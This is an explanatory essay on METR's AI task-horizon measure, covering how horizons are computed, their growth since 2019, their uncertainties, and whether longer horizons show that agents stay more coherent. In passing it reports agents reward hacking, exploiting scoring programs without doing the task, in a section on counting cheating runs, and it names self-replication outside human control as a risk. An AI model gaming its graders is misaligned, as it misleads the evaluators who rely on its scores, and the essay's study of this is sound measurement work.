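# Do growing AI task horizons show that agents are getting better at staying coherent over long tasks?

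## What is a task horizon, and what would it mean for a coherence gap to close?

A task horizon measures how hard a task an AI agent can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on its own by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. An agent with a 50% task horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for many leading models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI. It shows the best horizon doubling every few months.

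Some readers of the chart also conclude that agents are getting better at staying coherent. Long tasks require skill at each step, but the worker must also remember the goal, keep to a plan and catch mistakes before later work depends on them. Agents have often drifted, forgotten what they had already done and let errors accumulate. These readers reason that agents must be doing this less if they now complete tasks that take a person a full working day.

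Whether agents are getting better at staying coherent matters for safety. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the task horizon measure, lists self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the dangerous things that sufficiently capable AI could do. An agent that had to keep itself running for months without people would have nobody to restart it or remind it of its plan, so poor coherence could stop it even if it had every individual skill the job required.

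### How METR measures a horizon

METR chose to measure tasks in human time because ordinary benchmarks do not allow comparison over many years. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually of similar difficulty. Models fail most of the problems when the benchmark appears and solve most of them a few years later, after which it no longer separates one model from another. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the paper, said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, that the team wanted a single axis on which models from 2019 and 2025 could both appear.

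The original suite of 170 tasks has three parts. Sixty-six tasks are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning engineering projects of about eight hours each. In the middle of the range, a person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation and about an hour to write a script that converts data from one format to another. METR enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks in January 2026 and published a further update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's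 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

Human time is how long a skilled person with little prior context takes to complete a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the result. For the original suite, the professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and METR left the failures out of the average. The blog emptysqua.re objects that this biases the sample towards people who persist and succeed. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, defended the choice in a January 2026 METR note on the measure's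 limitations, saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He accepted that counting the failures would make the measured times longer. For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

The phrase "little prior context" makes a large difference to the scale. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines context as information that experienced employees use and that neither the task description nor most outside experts could supply. For example, a software package's maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package. When METR timed people on changes to its own internal code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A two-hour task on METR's scale therefore takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and possibly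 a few minutes for someone who already knows the project.

Time is also an odd measure of difficulty, and Filan pressed Rein on this. People who can solve a certain kind of differential equation may do so as quickly as people who can multiply by hand work out 67 times 34, yet the equation seems harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models can answer mathematical olympiad questions that very few people can solve, but still fail at slightly complicated errands. He suggested that the time a task takes people who know the field may better reflect the number of actions it requires, and so something like agency. He offered this as an intuition and warned against over-claiming, but it is the main reason to expect a link between horizons and coherence, since an agent has more to keep track of in a task with more actions.

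Once METR has the human times, it connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six separate times on each task in the main set (eight in the 2025 paper). Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A program scores the result, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, the threshold for passing is human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring program without doing the task.

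The success rates then go into a horizon curve, which plots an agent's probability of success against the human time of tasks. The time axis is logarithmic, so that each doubling of length covers the same distance. METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic, with two adjustable numbers:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, S(t) is the agent's probability of success, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, S is one half, whatever the value of b. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the same curve as σ(b(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit finds the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

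For an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 1, a one-hour task gives t/h = 0.25, so S = 1/1.25, or 80%. A 16-hour task gives t/h = 4, so S = 1/5, or 20%. The table compares this agent with one whose horizon is twice as long and one with the same horizon but a flatter curve.

| Human time of task | h = 4 hours, b = 1 | h = 8 hours, b = 1 | h = 4 hours, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 97% | 80% |
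| 1 hour | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% | 33% |

Two agents with the same four-hour horizon can have quite different success rates on one-hour tasks. The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). At 80%, the first agent's horizon is one hour.

The agent with the doubled horizon does better at every task length. Its failure rate on one-hour tasks, which have comparatively little to keep track of, falls from 20% to 11%. Real agents roughly fit this picture of the whole curve shifting to the right. In METR's March tests, curves that shared one steepness across all models predicted success on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate steepness for each model. A longer horizon therefore goes with fewer failures on short tasks as well as long ones, and we can't tell from the horizon alone what caused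 the improvement.

### What a horizon does not measure

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not the time it spends on them. Kwa describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. This contradicts Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which describes METR's chart as showing AI's "growing attention span", with the time that AI can stay on task doubling about every seven months. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster. They also take fewer actions, because they need to look up less and often produce in one go what a person would reach by trial and revision. An agent that succeeds on a 12-hour task may therefore have far fewer steps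 to keep consistent than a person who takes 12 hours to do it. An agent could also run for days on an easy, repetitive job without any change in its horizon.

A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that agents can automate. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that agents can do a day of a professional's work. METR notes that the professional has context its contractors lack, that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. Kwa adds that some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more labor.

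The 50% success rate that defines a task horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, the outcome depended on which task it was and hardly at all on luck within the run.

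### What counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Otherwise, anyone could build a very long task by stacking short ones. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching for particular facts in ten million words of text also fails the test, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each search a portion in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

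The argument about coherence depends heavily on this rule, because it excludes length that requires no coherence. But some of the remaining length may still require little. Rein described one of METR's hard tasks, in which the agent must find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. The agent has to know which published attack applies and how to adapt it. Rein called this task more "expertise-heavy" than "serial action-heavy".

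### Coherence, skill and the gap between them

Long-horizon coherence means keeping the goal, the plan and the knowledge of what has been done consistent through a long task, and correcting errors before they spread. Single-step skill is the ability to do the next piece of work when everything before it is in order. An agent that doesn't know any attack that works on the modified MD5 lacks skill, and would fail even with a perfect memory of its earlier attempts. An agent debugging a large program might instead fix one fault, move on to a second, and then undo the first fix because it has lost track of why it made the change. That agent was able to make both fixes but failed to stay coherent.

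Real failures include both kinds. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released a year later. GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 runs and o1 in only 2, which looks like a gain in coherence. Reasoning errors hardly changed, going from 6 to 7. Premature abandonment rose from 8 to 16, but it is hard to classify, since an agent may give up because it has lost track of the goal or because it cannot work out the next step. The samples are small, and o1's failures come from harder tasks because it succeeded on more of the easy ones.

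The coherence gap is the part of an agent's failure on long tasks that comes from losing coherence and not from lacking the skill for a single step. An invented case shows how one could measure it. Suppose that a task has ten steps and that an agent completes each step 98% of the time when somebody hands it that step alone, with a correct account of everything before it. If the agent lost nothing between steps, it would complete the whole task about 0.98^10, or 82%, of the time. If it actually completes the task 50% of the time, the gap is 32 percentage points. (The multiplication treats every slip as fatal, so an agent that repairs its own slips could do better than 82%.)

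Now suppose that a newer model completes each step 99.5% of the time and the whole task 63% of the time. Its higher success rate on whole tasks would give it a longer horizon on a suite of such tasks. But its success rate on the separate steps now predicts 95% success on the whole task, so the gap is still 32 points. For the gap to close, the whole-task success rate has to reach the rate predicted from the separate steps. METR's procedure scores only the whole task, so it provides only one of the two numbers needed to measure the gap.

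### The inference

The argument from growing horizons to growing coherence runs as follows.

1. Task horizons have grown exponentially; METR (2026), in its January release of the enlarged suite, put the long-run doubling time at 196 days.
2. Long tasks require coherence, because later steps depend on earlier ones.
3. So the agents that now succeed on longer tasks have become more coherent.
4. So coherence will keep improving as horizons grow, and the improvement will carry over to open-ended work.

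People seldom write out in full the argument that longer task horizons show greater coherence. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, reports a common form of it. After METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at the edge of the range METR can measure, many observers felt more strongly that AI systems were becoming autonomous at a surprising pace. The original paper partly supports the argument. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is part of coherence, reasoning is mostly a single-step skill, and reliability could reflect either. The paper does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

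Even if long tasks require coherence, we can conclude that agents have become more coherent only if a lack of coherence was what had kept them from succeeding on longer tasks. If agents were already coherent enough for a four-hour task and failed because they could not write a particular piece of code, learning to write that code would lengthen the horizon without making them more coherent. The forecast about open-ended work requires further assumptions. Kwa points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Because no task in the suite has an agent go back and forth with a person, he sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone.

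## How fast have task horizons grown, and how firm are the figures?

The argument that growing horizons show better coherence starts with the claim that horizons have grown exponentially, which holds up well. Since March 2025, METR has changed many of its tasks, moved to new testing software and fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. In every version, the best horizon doubles every three to seven months, depending on which years and tasks are included. The horizon of any single leading model is much less certain, and the estimate could often be off by a factor of two in either direction.

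### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues obtained the first trend by plotting the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line:

log₂ h = a + D/d

Here h is the horizon, D is the release date in days, d is the doubling time and a sets the height of the line. When D grows by d days, log₂ h grows by one, so the horizon doubles. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, d was about seven months. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that fitting the horizon curves does not use release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not from the fitting.

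A rough check with two models gives a similar answer. According to Lee, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take one about three hours, which is 5,400 times as long. That is a little over 12 doublings in the six and a half years between the two releases, or about one every six months.

The 66 single-step tasks could have distorted the trend, since they differ in kind from the rest and carry most of the weight for the earliest models. Kwa and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis without them, and the growth rate for 2023–2025 came within 11% of the rate for the whole period. They also found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has not adopted a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing. The early part of such a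 curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues projected from the trend that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able within five years to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

### More long tasks and a faster trend

By late 2025 the leading models were passing most of the tasks in METR's original set, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1). In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring program had errors or agents could easily exploit it. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

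The new set gave shorter doubling times for recent years. The table shows METR's figures, with confidence intervals where published, and the yearly growth that each TH1.1 figure implies.

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth at the TH1.1 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
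| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not rerun those models on the new tasks.

Growth seems to have sped up whichever task set we use, since the doubling time falls from 165 to 109 days on the TH1 tasks alone. But changing the tasks also made the trend steeper. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their measured horizons, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11% and GPT-5 gained 55%, going from about 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes with no change to the model itself. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. The new evaluation software had much less effect. When METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, every new horizon fell within the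 old confidence interval, though GPT-4o and o3 scored somewhat better in the old system.

Whether the speed-up is likely to last depends on its cause. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable part of the computing budget and can't keep expanding at the same rate.

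### From twelve hours to a working week

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours. In March, METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure and lowered the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had applied a penalty proportional to b², the square of the curve's steepness, which favored flatter curves. Most tasks are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, and the agent usually passes them. A flatter curve through those passes crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

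In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1's task set.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the range with longer tasks from a new set (TH2). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site that cites the news outlet The Information, the update found that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The article also reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. These figures come through two news outlets without confidence intervals, so they deserve less weight than METR's earlier ones.

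Press accounts also disagree on how the new pace compares with the old one. Both Faisal and Newsroom America write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues' figure was seven months, and four months is close to the TH1.1 figure for models released since 2023. The new figure of 3.6 months is almost the same as four months, but comparing it with seven suggests that growth has nearly doubled in speed. The comparison with seven months is between a recent period and one that goes back to 2019, and the TH1.1 table shows that growth was already faster in recent periods.

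The table below lists the horizons of leading models. Values marked uncorrected come from METR's January release, before the March correction, so the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 values are probably somewhat too high.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1, uncorrected |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 min – 1 h 46 min | TH1.1, uncorrected |
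| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min | TH1.1, uncorrected |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min | 58 min – 2 h 50 min | TH1.1, uncorrected |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h | TH1.1, uncorrected |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | TH1.1, uncorrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
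| Claude Mythos Preview | On METR's chart from May 2026 | About 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | None reported | TH2, press report |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 40 hours, so those two models alone cannot show that the horizon grew between February and September. The evidence for growth comes from the whole series. GPT-4's interval ends at seven minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's begins at nearly three hours, a gap too large for any plausible measurement error to explain.

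### Why one model's horizon is so uncertain

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing a new random mix of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing ones and fitting the curve again. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the set. For a model in the middle of the range, the interval typically runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. For a model that passes many of the hardest tasks, some of the random mixes contain few failures on long tasks, so they put almost no upper limit on the horizon.

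The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours. An older forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, made a similar complaint about TH1, which had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time. One or two more successes there would lengthen a horizon considerably. According to the post, most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI has said it trains its Codex models to do. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by collecting more training material of the same kinds, even without intending to game the chart.

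Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon depends heavily on one kind of task. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the model's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from the machine-learning projects in RE-Bench. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and notes that the model seems unusually good at optimization problems in general.

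The shape of the curve also affects the result. The logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, but agents occasionally do. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point toward longer tasks. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and most of them raise the 80% horizon.

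### How good are the human times?

METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in TH1. The times for these long tasks are therefore mostly researchers' estimates. Across all 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% whose human time is a value supplied by an expert.

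Measuring the rest would be expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. TH2 probably adds to the problem because it has even longer tasks.

METR checked how noisy the times are by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimated with measured times where it had both. It concluded that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error in measured times.

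Errors of this kind probably make the longest tasks look harder than they are. A task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This inflates the horizons of models that pass the longest tasks.

METR tried two ways to estimate how much errors in the human times inflate horizons. First, it capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons were still above eight hours, so a few tasks with badly overestimated times cannot fully explain the long horizons. Second, it added random noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose as the noise increased, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, though it could be anywhere from zero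 to 60%.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR says that most of its human testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical workers. A bias that affects all tasks equally makes the hours hard to interpret but does not change the growth rate. If another group of programmers would have taken twice as long on every task, every horizon would double, and "four hours" would become "eight hours". But log₂ h would go up by one for every model, so the slope of the line and the doubling time would stay the same.

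An error that affects only the long tasks changes the growth rate, because only recent models have horizons long enough to be affected. The change is small compared with the growth. Cutting a horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at the TH1.1 pace for models since 2024. Even a 60% cut would remove only 1.3 of the six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

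### When the agent cheats

Scoring gets harder as agents get better at reward hacking, because METR's reviewers must decide whether to change the score of each run where they find it.

How to count cheating runs is partly a matter of principle. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the agent could not have done the work honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving it out bases the horizon only on runs in which the agent did not cheat, and these may be the easier ones.

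For a leading model, the choice can change the horizon several times over. Suppose that the scoring program passes an agent on 70% of its runs at eight-hour tasks, and that reviewers find cheating in runs amounting to 20 of those 70 percentage points. Suppose also that its horizon curve has a steepness of b = 0.6, which is close to what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The formula for the horizon curve can be rearranged to give the horizon from the success rate S at any task length t:

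h = t × (S / (1 − S))^(1/b)

The same agent behavior gives different horizons depending on how METR counts the cheating runs. If they count as successes, S is 70% and the horizon is about 33 hours. If METR leaves them out, S is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the horizon is about 19 hours. If they count as failures, S is 50% and the horizon is eight hours. With a steeper curve of b = 1, the three horizons would be about 19, 13 and eight hours, so the flat curves of recent models make the horizon more sensitive to this choice.

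### Does every doubling represent the same progress?

A straight line on METR's chart would mean steady progress, with each doubling as large a step as the last, if tasks became harder for agents by the same amount whenever the time they take humans doubled. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that it fails over an important part of the range.

METR's method is a version of a technique that test designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. It gives each model an ability α, and the horizon curve then becomes a straight line in log₂ t:

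log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and β replaces the steepness b. Nguyen and Fithian replace log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth curve that never goes down. All models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI in general. In a more detailed version, each task can also be harder or easier than its human time predicts, and tasks from the same family resemble one another.

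The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly any harder for a model than a five-minute one. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian think the step from four minutes to 15 may be very small. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

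The leading models crossed the flat stretch at the very start of the faster period. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025. The doubling time for models since 2024 is therefore probably short partly because horizons were easier to double on that stretch of the scale.

The flat stretch can't account for all of the growth, because the horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward lie above it. Between that model and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, the horizon grew from one hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days. With the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 120 days. Growth since early 2025 has thus been fast even where Nguyen and Fithian find that human time tracks difficulty well. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

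It is much harder to say how long this growth will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, fits four growth models to the TH1.1 results. The models match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Forecasts from the same chart can also go out of date within months. In April 2026, Lee expected week-long tasks to come within reach in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. If The Information's report of METR's November results is right, GPT-6 Astra reached that length in 2026.

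## Does success on longer tasks require better coherence, or only more skill?

Some long tasks clearly demand coherence, such as METR's example of debugging a complex system. Others take a person a long time because they involve looking things up, typing a lot of code or waiting for a good idea. Measuring tasks by human time doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so an agent's horizon can grow whichever kind it learns to do.

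### The evidence that agents recover better from mistakes

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth partly to agents adapting better to mistakes. They based their explanation mostly on transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did in each run. They picked out groups of tasks, such as training machine-learning models, working out what a compiled program does, and hacking puzzles, on which newer models did much better than older ones. Contractors then read every model's runs on those tasks and suggested reasons for the improvement.

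Some of these runs show newer models recovering better from mistakes. On one task, debugging a small amount of Python code, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to fix the resulting error and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, added code in the wrong place and made several bad repairs that left duplicate functions and indentation errors. It then rewrote the whole file, which worked. Changing approach after a series of failures is part of staying coherent. But GPT-4 Turbo may not have understood the error, and a model that understands an error immediately has no failed repairs to keep track of.

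The same doubt applies to the count of failed runs, in which GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions far more often than o1. Kwa and colleagues treat this count as quantitative evidence that newer models adapt better. But it compares only two models, and o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so the count gives no information about what drove the later growth from under an hour to about a working week.

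Many of the other improvements in the transcripts are in single-step skills. GPT-3 could not write commands in the required format even after a reminder. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by adding each line with a separate command, whereas o1-preview edited files without trouble. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked for the tallest one completed that year, while o1-preview read the question correctly. Better file editing also shortens the work, so an agent that writes a script in one command has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that uses thirty.

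The agents did badly when they got no feedback on whether they were right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when agents had to test their guesses sparingly. On another task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. Much of their recovery from mistakes thus began with an error message. A single mistake seldom does much harm on METR's tasks, so an agent can do well on them even if it notices errors only after an error message. In work without tests, the same agent's undetected errors could spread.

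### Why human time might track coherence

METR could have ranked tasks by how hard people say they are, or by how many people succeed at them, instead of by how long they take people. Rein defended human time by telling Filan that he would expect both alternatives to reflect how much expertise a task needs, which other benchmarks already cover. Expertise has also been a poor guide to what is difficult for machines. In the 1940s, the cost of paying people to multiply ten-digit numbers would have made the task look very hard for a machine, yet computers soon did it easily.

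Rein hopes that human time instead reflects the number of actions a task requires. METR has tried to analyze tasks by number of actions, but Rein said it had been hard to get good insights and that he had become more pessimistic about the approach.

A reader of a critical essay by Adam Scholl offered a more theoretical argument for the link between task length and coherence. Solving an unfamiliar problem means trying options, learning from the results and revising one's understanding of the problem. Possible paths multiply with every step, so a worker who can't discard bad paths, or whose smaller plans stop serving the main goal, will not finish. If typing, reading and routine calculation take up little of a person's time, the hours spent on a task roughly measure how much of this searching it required.

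### What fills the hours

METR's recordings suggest that people spend much of their time on routine work. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the human attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic). A model reads instructions in seconds and already knows most such facts, so part of the time a task takes a human goes to work that the agent doesn't have to do.

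Agents also take far fewer actions than people do, about 10 to 50 on METR's longer tasks by Rein's September 2025 estimate. If an agent completes an eight-hour task in 50 actions, each action replaces nearly ten minutes of human work. An agent that learned to replace 20 minutes of work per action could complete a 16-hour task in the same 50 actions. Its horizon would be about twice as long, but it would have no more actions to keep consistent.

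An agent that takes few actions may still have a lot to keep track of. Rein said that agents do a lot of reasoning before each action, and the limit on a run was about eight million tokens. A long program written in one go also has to be consistent throughout. But this is different from having to remember, on the third day of a project, why something changed on the first.

One of METR's tests on its own code shows that people and agents can find the same job hard for different reasons. The simplest job for the code's maintainers was adding comments to ten Python files, which took them less than five minutes. An outside contractor needed 93 minutes, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed in all 30 of their runs. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. Since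 none of the steps was difficult, the models' failure supports the view that agents of that time had a coherence gap. The test also shows that a task can take a person 93 minutes because of a problem that the agent doesn't have.

### Scholl's objection

Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that time can serve as a common measure of difficulty, because tasks can be hard in different ways, requiring physical labor, computation, persuasion or scientific insight. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether there is any coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. He also suggests that a good measure of agency in AI should help to describe differences between people, and he can't think of a sense in which Isaac Newton's unusual productivity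 came from a long "time horizon".

One reader replied that AI systems may fail for different reasons than people do. Working memory limits much of human thought, the reader argued, but among creatures with much larger working memories, differences in ability would come from something else. This is a fair answer to the Newton check, but it makes human time a worse guide to coherence. If people take hours partly because they can hold so little in mind, a model that can process a whole project at once might finish the same task without having become any better at managing long work.

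Another reader defended horizons as an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws that predict how a language model's error falls as developers make it larger. People could use those laws without a theory of why they held. Scholl broadly accepted the comparison, though he thinks the evidence for scaling laws is stronger. The defence supports forecasting future horizons from the trend, but it doesn't show that coherence is improving, because a trend can be regular even when several abilities contribute to it in changing proportions.

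### Two tasks of eight hours

Two invented tasks show how different abilities can produce the same horizon. One is to move a company's records into a new database, which takes 40 steps of 12 minutes each, with every step relying on choices made earlier. The other is to break a flawed encryption program. A person spends most of the day trying ideas until one works, then needs three short steps to finish.

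Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 98.3% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It completes the 40-step database task 0.983^40, or about 50%, of the time. On the encryption task, it has the right idea 53% of the time and then gets all three steps right 95% of the time, so it also succeeds about 50% of the time. The table compares this agent with two improved versions. One makes half as many mistakes per step, and the other has the right idea 75% of the time.

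| Agent | Database task (40 dependent steps) | Encryption task (one hard idea) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half as many mistakes per step | 71% | 52% | 61% |
| Has the right idea more often | 50% | 71% | 61% |

If a test suite contained equal numbers of both tasks, the two improved agents would have the same success rate on eight-hour tasks. With a horizon curve steepness of 1, their 61% success rate would give each a 50% horizon of about 12.5 hours. Only the agent that makes fewer mistakes has become better at work with many dependent steps. The other could break the encryption program even if it lost track of its plan after four steps.

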